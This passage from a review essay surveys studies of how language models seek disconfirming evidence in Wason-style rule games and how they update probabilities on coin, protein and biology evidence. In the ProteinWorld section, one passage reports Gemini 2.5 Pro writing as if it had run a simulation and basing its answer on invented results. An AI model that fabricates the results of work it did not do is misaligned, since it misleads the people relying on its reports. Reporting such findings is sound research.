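"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean testing cases that should not fit the hypothesis (negative tests), or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Klayman and Ha recommend the second, but most experiments count the first. Klayman and Ha also point to a 1980 experiment in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED", where DAX meant increasing and MED meant everything else. Participants did much better than usual, although they ran even fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each.

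### The game as a test for language models

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turned the puzzle into a benchmark with 50 hidden rules. A model could test up to 30 triples and then had one chance to state the rule exactly, as a line of code. Of the 20 models tested in autumn 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 14 rules out of 50. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, early reasoning models, found 13 and 12. Several weaker models wasted tests on triples they had already tried. DeepSeek-v2.5 did this nearly ten times per game.

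Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran 16 tests on average before stopping, while o1-preview ran only 8. Banatt and colleagues attribute the o1 models' lower scores to gathering too little evidence, which recalls the students who announced a rule after three or four triples. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science* found a similar problem in Eleusis, a card game with a secret rule. A model's caution in committing to an answer affected its score almost as much as its ability to find the answer, and every model was overconfident.

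The WILT paper names confirmation bias as a common failure, in which a model settles on a plausible rule and keeps proposing triples that fit it. The paper gives examples but does not measure how often this happened. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight models. Three of them were tested both with and without written reasoning, which makes eleven configurations. These three are from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

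Each episode began with a triple that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For instance, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of three and have their largest number in the middle. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. It was never told whether a guess was right. The 80 episodes came from four sets of four rules, with five starting triples per set and each rule in the set used once as the hidden rule for each triple. An episode counted as solved if any guess was correct, a more lenient standard than WILT's, which allows only one answer.

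To measure confirmation bias, the researchers compared each proposed triple with the guess the model had just stated. Another language model turned the guess into a short program, which checked whether the triple fitted. The score is

I:C = incompatible tests in all episodes ÷ compatible tests in all episodes

counting only the tests before the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.14 means one incompatible test for about every seven compatible ones. Wason averaged a ratio for each person and compared each reason with later triples too, so his 1.79 and 0.24 are not on the same scale.

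The table gives the results for the ordinary instructions and for two alternative prompts, "Think-in-Opposites" and "Dual-Goal".

| Configuration | Solved, ordinary | Solved, Opposites | Solved, Dual-Goal | I:C, ordinary | I:C, Opposites | I:C, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With written reasoning* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
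| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| *Without written reasoning* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
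| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Under the ordinary instructions, every configuration proposed more compatible triples than incompatible ones. Across models and prompts, a higher ratio was associated with more solved episodes, with or without written reasoning.

Switching on written reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but lowered the ratio each time, from 0.50 to 0.14 in the largest. Many of the successes without reasoning also did not come from testing. GPT-4o, for example, solved nine episodes, all with its first guess, before trying any triples. Excluding such first-guess successes, the three Qwen3 models found the rule through testing in 16 of 240 episodes without written reasoning and 48 with it. Because a smaller share of their tests were incompatible when they used reasoning, it must have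 helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias, for the reason Klayman and Ha gave. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are broad, such as "at least one odd number", which covers seven triples in eight, but "all end with 1" covers only one in a thousand. If a model starts from −1, −21, −81 under that rule and guesses "all odd", its hypothesis is too broad, so it should make a positive test. Trying 3, 5, 7 would immediately show that the guess is wrong, yet the ratio would count that test as a sign of confirmation bias.

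### Two prompts borrowed from experiments on people

The Think-in-Opposites prompt comes from a 2023 study by Erika Branchini and colleagues. The prompt tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test whether that triple still fits the rule. The Dual-Goal prompt is a version of the DAX and MED task, in which the model must state a rule for each class.

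Think-in-Opposites raised the success of the models that wrote out their reasoning by an average of 12 percentage points and Dual-Goal by 15, and the ratio rose as well. The paper's headline figure, an improvement from 42 to 56 per cent, is the average over these six configurations and both prompts. Over all eleven configurations, average success rose only from 32 to 39 per cent.

Without written reasoning, Think-in-Opposites added 6 points on average and Dual-Goal took 6 away. Dual-Goal hurt Qwen3-32B the most, reducing its solved episodes from 26 to 8. Its correct first guesses, made before any testing, dropped from 18 to 8, so bad tests can't have caused that part of the loss. Having to state two rules in a fixed format may have interfered. The rest of the loss came from episodes solved after testing, which fell from 8 to 0.

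The kind of rule also made a large difference. With written reasoning, Dual-Goal raised average success from 14 to 72 per cent on rules about sign, such as "all negative", but lowered it from 65 to 57 per cent on rules about properties such as being prime or a cube. Think-in-Opposites had smaller effects but raised the average for every kind of rule, so its benefit seems more general, even though Dual-Goal has the higher average.

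A prompt might help a model simply by making it think for longer. Qwen3-8B wrote nearly twice as much per turn under Dual-Goal as under the ordinary instructions. But QwQ-32B improved from 50 to 59 per cent under Think-in-Opposites even though it wrote less and its share of incompatible tests hardly changed, so neither length nor that share can be the whole explanation.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried the opposites prompt in an easier game, where they gave the three Qwen3 reasoning models a list of equally likely candidate rules and only four tests. The prompt roughly doubled the ratio in the two larger models, but their success rates barely changed, staying at 79 per cent for the 14-billion model and rising from 77 to 79 per cent for the 32-billion model. The smallest model improved from 69 to 78 per cent. The researchers suggest that the game was too easy for strategy to matter much.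 Another explanation is that, when the candidate rules are listed, the best test is the one that divides them most evenly, whether or not it fits the rule the model currently favours, and choosing such tests is a different skill from making negative tests.

### Training the habit into a model

A prompt works only when someone includes it, so the researchers tried to train the models to behave this way without it. They recorded 1,600 training games played under the opposites prompt, with different hidden rules from those in the final test. Then they gave a model only the ordinary instructions and trained it to imitate the recorded test turns, including the written reasoning. Training a model on another model's outputs, or on its own outputs from a different prompt, is called distillation.

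Qwen3-32B improved from 41 to 64 per cent after training on its own games. Qwen3-8B improved from 21 to 35 per cent in the same way, though that gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Qwen3-8B reached 59 per cent when it learned from the larger model's opposites games, and 44 per cent when it learned from the larger model's ordinary games. The ordinary games did not significantly change its ratio, so much of what it gained from the larger model may be general skill at the game.

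The researchers tested whether the training carried over by using the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised to study how children learn about causes. A machine switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In this version, the rule required all of the blickets, at least one or exactly one, and the model had to find both the blickets and the rule. Qwen3-32B solved 57 per cent of 192 episodes before training on the number game and 77 per cent after it. Qwen3-8B showed no clear gain, with 32 per cent before training and 34 per cent after. The untrained Qwen3-32B solved 86 per cent when given an opposites prompt written for blickets.

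In some of the Blicket results, models ran more incompatible tests but succeeded less often. Without written reasoning, the opposites prompt raised Qwen3-32B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.33, but its success rate fell from 64 to 56 per cent. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern.

The last comparison used two sets of hard competition mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME. After each wrong answer, the models were told it was wrong and could try again, up to five times. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33 to 60 per cent on AIME and from 30 to 40 per cent on BeyondAIME. The larger model's gains, from 73 to 80 and from 52 to 54 per cent, were too small to distinguish from chance.

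Training on a game about triples surprisingly helped the models with mathematics, but they did not have to look for evidence against their answers because the researchers supplied it. The models got better at finding a different answer after a rejection, which Wason's students also found hard. The mathematics comparison also lacks a model trained on ordinary number games, so we can't tell whether thinking in opposites produced the gain or whether any long practice at guessing, testing and guessing again would have done so.

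### Hidden categories instead of hidden sums

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2, 4, 6 task with words, partly because models have very probably read about that task in training. In one game the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" (a mammal, a bird and another mammal) and has to find the category they share. The answer is "animal", but the examples all come from a narrower category, vertebrates. A player who suspects "vertebrate" can keep naming three more vertebrates until the game ends and will always be told that they fit. Naming an ant, a spider and a snail would show that the category is wider.

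The researchers built 100 such games from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. A game lasted up to 20 turns. On each turn the player either tested three items and stated its current hypothesis, or guessed the category. A correct guess ended the game, and a wrong one used up a turn, though the player learned that it was wrong. The language model that played the game also served as the referee, in separate calls.

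Of the twelve models that played, GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 per cent of its games, GPT-OSS-120B 68 per cent and GLM-5 58 per cent. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41 per cent. The smallest models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, used extended reasoning but won only 12 and 21 per cent, less than any model without it.

Here confirmation bias means the share of tests that are positive. It was 27 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66 and 82 per cent for the models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, those with a higher share tended to win fewer games (rank correlation −0.779). In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, a typical player wins about 75 per cent of the time if 20 per cent of its tests are positive, and about 20 per cent of the time if 80 per cent are. Mistakes by the referee had no clear effect.

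Unlike the earlier studies, this one also recorded how the hypothesis related to the true category at each test, using GPT-5-Mini to classify the pairs. For almost every model, the hypothesis was narrower than the true category in more than half of the test turns, as the designers intended. The classifications also showed how often a test refuted the player's hypothesis, ranging from 18 per cent of tests for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between the refutation rate and the share of positive tests was −0.937.

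Refuting a hypothesis helps only if the player can think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat but won fewer games. In the games they lost, most models spent more turns on hypotheses that partly overlapped with the true category, so they were no longer moving from a narrow category to the wider ones that contain it. Many proposed hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one hypothesis about such surface features in 92 per cent of the games it lost. Some strong models reached the right category but then abandoned it or ran out of turns without guessing.

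### How much of the link is built into the games

A positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is narrower than the truth. In games designed to produce narrow hypotheses, a player that makes only positive tests always gets the answer "conform", so only a wrong guess can reveal its mistake. Llama-4-Maverick played much like this, with 82 per cent positive tests and about seven guesses per game. The design therefore largely explains the correlation of −0.937 and partly explains the link between negative testing and winning.

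Bertolazzi and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because science often replaces a theory with a broader one, as relativity did with Newton's mechanics. They do not claim that negative tests are always better. Science also has to narrow claims that are too broad, such as the claim that a drug helps everyone with a disease when it helps only some. In a game that required narrowing, the player might see a sparrow, an owl and an eagle, suspect "animal", and need to discover that the answer is "bird". Naming a dog or a trout would show that "animal" is too broad. A model with a fixed habit of negative testing would do badly, because it would keep naming things that are not animals, such as hammers and chairs, and learn nothing from the answers.

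All twelve models faced the same games, yet some made mostly negative tests and others made few, so the design did not dictate their choice of tests. GPT-5.2-Chat may have inferred that its hypothesis was probably too narrow, or it may tend to make negative tests whatever its hypothesis. It may also have recognised Wason's puzzle under the new vocabulary. Mixing games with narrow and broad hidden categories would help to separate these explanations by showing whether the model changes its strategy to suit its hypothesis.

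Some of the positive testing could also be a result of losing rather than a cause of it. Positive tests made up 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50 per cent in the games it lost, but a player that cannot think of another hypothesis may keep testing the one it has. The comparison of prompts in the number game is better evidence of cause, because the same models played the same episodes with only the instructions changed. It shows that telling a reasoning model to test opposites helps it find rules that are mostly broader than its guesses. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from making more negative tests, whether the same advice would do harm where hypotheses tend to be too broad, or whether people and models make these errors for the same reasons.

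### Newer models

The published versions of Wason's game appear to have tested models only up to the generation of GPT-5.2-Chat, which are no longer the strongest. The closest evidence about current models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which players must discover the rules by acting and watching what happens. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent when Anthropic released it in July 2026, the highest score at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.

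The strongest models can therefore now discover hidden rules through their own actions, and would probably do much better at Wason's game than the models described here. The scores don't show how they do it, because they measure progress through a game, not whether the player expected a move to succeed or fail. Some current models still do poorly, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 3 and 6 per cent when tested in October 2026.

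## Do models change their beliefs by as much as the evidence warrants?

In Wason's game a model has to find its own evidence, but in other experiments researchers give it the evidence and measure how much its stated probability changes. The model may update in the wrong direction, like the reader who counts a failed drug trial as support, or in the right direction by the wrong amount. To judge the amount, researchers need to know how much the probability should have changed, which they can work out in two ways.

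One way to test this is to set a problem in which every probability is known. In the 1960s, psychologists drew poker chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours and asked people, after each draw, which bag they thought it was. If 70 per cent of the chips in one bag are red and 30 per cent in the other, each red chip drawn favours the first bag by a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or 3.7 decibans. Bayes' rule then gives a single correct answer after any number of draws. People usually changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by too little.

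The other way to test a model's changes in belief is to compare its probabilities with what turned out to be true. Nobody can calculate the correct probability that a drug activates a particular gene, given some results from other cells. But if a model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of a thousand such claims, about 800 should be true, and claims should turn out true more often after results that raise the model's probability for them. This method can test judgement about real evidence, but only over many cases.

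### Coins, films and long games

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in artificial worlds. In the simplest task, a model watched up to 100 flips of a coin that might be biased and had to predict the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so eight heads in ten flips give 0.75. The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But the small models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

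In a second task, the models read descriptions of four types of film viewer, then saw 50 ratings by one viewer, with the titles removed. They had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The researchers measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's answer into the exactly calculated one. Between the smallest Llama model and the largest, this error fell from 61 to 45 per cent for the viewer's type but rose from 28 to 53 per cent for the predicted rating. Some error was unavoidable because the exact calculation used more detailed information about the viewers than the models received, but that does not explain why the largest model predicted ratings worse than the smallest.

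The form of the question may partly explain this. The researchers read each probability from the model's choice between answer options, before it could write any reasoning. If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the best guess for any single flip is heads. A large model that put nearly all its probability on "heads" may have been picking the best answer instead of estimating a frequency, and doing the same with ratings would make its predictions too concentrated.

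Two further tasks used conversations. In one, models judged whether a person describing a social conflict was at fault. They were more lenient after talking with that person than after reading the same facts, though larger models became less lenient as evidence against the person accumulated. In the other, a medical triage task, models recognised emergencies but misjudged 54 to 95 per cent of cases labelled "urgent", often calling them emergencies, even when the patient described the symptoms accurately.

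*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tracks how models update their beliefs over longer interactions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games against an opponent whose type was hidden. In the simplest game, the opponent was one of two types, which chose between actions A and B with different known probabilities, so the researchers could calculate how much each move shifted the odds between the types. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the opponent's type from the language model's internal activity.

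Both kinds of belief followed the correct updates less closely as the game went on. The correlation between the probe's updates and the correct ones fell below half its starting value by the tenth round, and by the third turn in a card game and a word game. In Llama, the updates measured by the probe began at about the right size and later became too small. The probe makes errors of its own, but the models' stated beliefs also got worse. Each prompt repeated the whole history and was still short, so missing information can't be the cause. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and the middle moves were the hardest, so the model may have made less use of evidence from the middle of the game.

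### Invented proteins and exact answers

None of these results shows what a model can do when it has time to calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models with and without written reasoning, and then with and without the ability to run code.

The researchers first checked whether the models' numbers followed the rules of probability. One check was for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to its only alternative should be willing to pay £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out £1. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this kind of error when it gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55 per cent chance that someone else would. The researchers also looked for models that gave different probabilities to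 two wordings of the same event, or a higher probability to a stock falling below $140 than to it falling below $150.

There were ten scenarios for each kind of error. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, nearly every one of the three could be exploited in more than half of the scenarios. When a model answered all the related questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. The test probably exaggerates the inconsistency between chats, because the models' answers vary randomly and the researchers counted any discrepancy. Consistency is also easier within a single chat, where a model can see its first answer and only has to subtract it from one.

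The next test was the game of 20 Questions, with 40 hidden animals. The model kept a list of animals and judged how well each fitted all the answers so far. The researchers worked out what those judgements should have been from the model's own answers to single questions about each animal. For example, a model that confidently answers that penguins swim and that they lay eggs should not judge a penguin a worse fit after a "yes" to both questions. This tests whether the model combines evidence consistently, regardless of whether its answers about animals are correct.

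ProteinWorld, in contrast, has an external right answer. Each of its invented sciences has eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and the prompt gives the probability of every result for every protein. In a small example with four proteins, all equally likely at first, one experiment gave a value of −1.47. That result was about 29 times as probable for a protein called xylocorein as for one called nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The exact posterior probabilities are therefore 0.967 for xylocorein and 0.033 for nebulase. Without written reasoning, Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favoured the right protein but moved the odds between the two by only 2.6 decibans, when the evidence warranted nearly 15. With reasoning, it applied the formula to each protein and got the exact answer.

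Without reasoning, all five models ended both games giving the right answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner choosing its own experiments. When the three models that could reason in writing did so, their answers in the simple version of ProteinWorld were almost exact, and Gemma matched the ideal reasoner throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by a length limit. Models often wrote thousands of words rechecking a result that was already correct.

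In the hard version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the answer, so one has to estimate it by simulating many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem. The reference answer is itself an estimate from simulation.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
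| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set the problem up correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. It then wrote as if it had run one and based its conclusion on invented results. Gemma, given the same kind of problem, noticed that it had no way to run code. When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it made rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 0.42. No later result can raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation. Over all 40 runs, its beliefs were close to the reference, and it identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner did.

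### Real results from biology

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used real outcomes as the yardstick. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 episodes for training and another 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three fields of biology. Each episode concerns a hypothesis that a real experiment or study had directly tested:

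- a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells
- a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene in order to grow
- a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

The researchers hid the direct result and showed the model up to 16 other results, some closely related to the hypothesis and others unrelated. In one episode, the hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model reads that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. It must decide how much each result matters for the stomach cells, where the hidden experiment found a rise in activity.

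Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol took the test in the summer of 2026, with their reasoning effort set to high. Given one true and one false hypothesis from the same field, Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But without adjustment, their probabilities had worse Brier scores than answering 0.5 every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Half the hypotheses are true, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288.

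The main problem was that their probabilities were too low overall, which may be less of a failure than it seems. In the source data, only about 9 per cent of drug measurements show a significant effect, and about 10 per cent of gene tests show that the cells need the gene. The researchers raised the share of true hypotheses to half, so a model that expected the usual rate would start too low. Opus 5's scores fit this explanation. It did badly on drugs (0.338) and on genes that cancer cells need (0.292), but beat 0.25 in genetics (0.202), where the source is a catalogue of mostly positive findings.

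Telling the models to assume a prior of 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking. Igoe and colleagues also rescaled each model's probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes, which brought Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.206. The models' answers were therefore informative but on the wrong scale. These scores can't show whether a model started with a bad prior or misread the evidence, so the researchers also examined the models' updates directly.

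### How large the updates should have been

For this they took 768 of the test episodes and asked for a probability before any evidence and again with each added result. The difference between successive answers, in decibans, is the weight the model gave to the new result. On average, every model moved up after supporting results, down after contrary ones and only a little after inconclusive ones. (The genetics catalogue has no contrary results of this kind, so the comparison of directions covers the other two fields.)

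Igoe and colleagues calculated a slope called beta to judge the size of the updates. Suppose a model often gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 0.5, and half of these hypotheses turn out true when a result hardly changes that probability. When a result raises the probability to 0.8, the model has multiplied the odds by 4, an update of 6 decibans. The table shows what beta would be for different outcomes.

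| Hypotheses that prove true after a move from 0.5 to 0.8 | Change in the odds, in decibans | Beta | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 6 | 1 | The update was the right size |
| 67 per cent | 3 | 0.5 | The model overreacted, and should have moved half as far |
| 89 per cent | 9 | 1.5 | The model underreacted |

The actual calculation combines updates of many sizes and compares only those that began from similar beliefs, so a poor prior does not directly affect it. It requires known outcomes. Without them, researchers can use the Martingale Score, which measures only whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its updates.

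Every model had a beta below 1, meaning it overreacted to the evidence. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, had the lowest beta, 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less.

Some of this apparent overreaction is noise. If a model answers 0.5 and then 0.6 when asked again with the same evidence, it will seem to have updated by 1.8 decibans, but that change is unrelated to the truth. Such changes pull beta towards zero. Each probability in this analysis was a single answer, so the figures exaggerate how much the chatbots overreacted to the evidence itself. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers would show by how much.

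A model can also overreact to single results and still learn little overall. After all 16 results, Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of 1.4 decibans, equivalent to going from a probability of 0.50 to 0.58. No other model moved so little. Its larger swings must have partly cancelled out, and some came from evidence that experts thought less relevant. In the drug episodes, for example, it gave more weight to a summary of a drug's effects across the whole genome than to measurements of the gene in question. The researchers accept that the experts' ranking could be wrong in some of these cases.

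### Training on what turned out to be true

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 96,000 episodes, producing a family of models called Ibis0. Two of them, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first, received a reward of 1 − (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability. Under this rule, a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual estimate. If 70 per cent of a certain kind of hypothesis are true, a model that gives 0.7 loses 0.21 on average, while one that gives 1 loses 0.30. A third model, the classifier, produces a single number instead of text and was trained with a different rule that also favours stating the actual estimate. Other researchers have instead trained models to imitate an exact Bayesian program.

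The table compares them with the untrained models. The last two columns are in decibans, and zero is the ideal in both.

| Model | Chance of ranking a true hypothesis above a false one | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Effect of putting a key result first | Error in combining opposite results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.215 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
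| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.73 | 0.207 | 0.206 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately had a beta of 0.89, the only beta statistically compatible with 1. The classifier made the best predictions, but its beta was only 0.41, and noise can't explain the low value, because the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A model can evidently predict well without weighing each result properly. In genetics, the classifier gave the right answer an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any evidence, so part of its success there came from what it learned in training. For 53 per cent of the genetics test episodes, the hidden result had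 appeared as evidence in the training data, but leaving those episodes out barely changed the scores.

Training taught the models how confident to be more than it taught them biology that applies across fields. When the researchers trained a classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 58 and 86 per cent of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Some of the calibration improvement may have carried over only because the classifier learned that half the hypotheses are true, which holds in every field.

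The fifth column of the table shows order effects. The researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral ones. The order should make no difference, but the classifier gave the result more weight when it came first, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to about 0.56. Opus 5 gave it only slightly more weight when it came later, equivalent to a difference between 0.50 and 0.48. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no detectable effect.

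For the last column, they took a supporting result and made an opposite copy of it, for example by turning a rise in a gene's activity into an equal fall. They showed the model each result alone, then both together. If the two results are independent evidence, the weight of the pair should equal the sum of their separate weights. GPT-5.6-Sol came closest. This standard is a little too strict, because two results that flatly contradict each other also give a reader reason to doubt the experiments, but that doubt probably doesn't explain the untrained Qwen3's error of 7.5 decibans.

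### Using beliefs to choose the next experiment

Good probabilities should also help a model decide what to test. The standard measure of a test's value is its expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

For a hypothesis with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. If the mouse in Sodian, Zaitchik and Carey's story is equally likely to be big or small, the box with the small opening has an expected gain of 1 bit and the box with the large opening has an expected gain of 0. Most real tests fall in between. A test that comes out positive 80 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true, and 20 per cent if it is false, moves a probability of 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. Either result leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain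 is 0.28 bits.

Igoe and colleagues applied this to 512 test episodes in each field. They hid the results of 16 experiments and compared methods for choosing which to reveal. In their method, the Ibis0 classifier estimated how likely each experiment was to come out positive, and a second trained model wrote one plausible positive result and one plausible negative result. The classifier then updated on each result, and the method chose the experiment with the largest expected gain. The first experiment it chose yielded 0.155 bits on average. When the researchers asked models to pick directly, their choices yielded at most 0.062 bits, and random choice yielded 0.023.

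That is about 2.5 times the information, but the comparison favours the new method because the researchers measured the gain by the change in the classifier's own beliefs, which the method was meant to change. The method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5's choices when they measured how much probability ended up on the correct conclusion. It needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of confidence. Ibis0 had no advantage when asked to pick an experiment itself, so better calibration helped only when a program did the calculation.

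Filbry and colleagues found no such benefit from outside calculation in 20 Questions. Reasoning models that did everything in one prompt guessed animals about as well as BED-LLM, a program that computes the expected gain outside the model. The tasks may explain the difference. A good question about animals splits the remaining candidates evenly, and a model can check this by counting. To choose a biology experiment, it has to estimate how much a result in one kind of cell would change its beliefs about another.

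### Why the studies disagree

The same distinction probably explains most of the gap between ProteinWorld and EDB-Bio. ProteinWorld's prompts contain every likelihood, so a model that knows Bayes' rule only has to calculate, which it can do with code. In the encorafenib episode, the model must judge how probable a rise in the gene's activity in skin cells would be if the drug also raised it in stomach cells, and how probable if it did not. If the model gets the ratio wrong, the posterior will be wrong even if code does the calculation. Filbry and colleagues conclude that current models with tools could already make complex updates in scientific discovery. Their results support this for problems where someone has written down the likelihoods, which scientists often can't do.

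Written reasoning accounts for much of the remaining difference, and the best evidence for this is Filbry and colleagues' comparison of the same models with reasoning on and off. Samanta and colleagues tested models of at most 70 billion parameters and gave them no chance to reason before each probability, so their results are a poor guide to how a frontier model would handle a biased coin. But reasoning is not enough when the model has to judge relevance. It improved Qwen3's Brier score on EDB-Bio only from 0.334 to 0.297, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted despite reasoning.

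The studies also differ on whether models update too much or too little. Sobotka and colleagues report a slope too, but theirs compares the model's update with the correct one, so a value below 1 means that the model updated too little, whereas a beta below 1 in EDB-Bio means that it updated too much. Even allowing for this, the results show no single tendency. Gemma underreacted to a protein measurement that nearly settled the question, the larger models in the coin task updated too much, and Llama's updates shrank as a game continued.

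Code might still help with evidence like EDB-Bio's if the model could also search the underlying data. The model could then count how often a drug that affects a gene in one kind of cell also affects it in another, and use that frequency instead of guessing. Igoe and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the figures from the drug experiments, without the names of any drugs, genes or cells. It scored 0.221 on the drug hypotheses, about the same as Opus 5's 0.223 after rescaling, which suggests how much the numbers alone can provide.

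## Do models revise a conclusion they have already stated?

In a conversation, a language model's earlier answers are part of its input, so a conclusion it has stated may affect how it treats later evidence. The model can fail in opposite ways, by keeping an answer because it has already given it or by giving up a correct answer because someone disagrees. Counting how often a model changes its answer can't show whether either failure is occurring.

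### When a model can see its own answer

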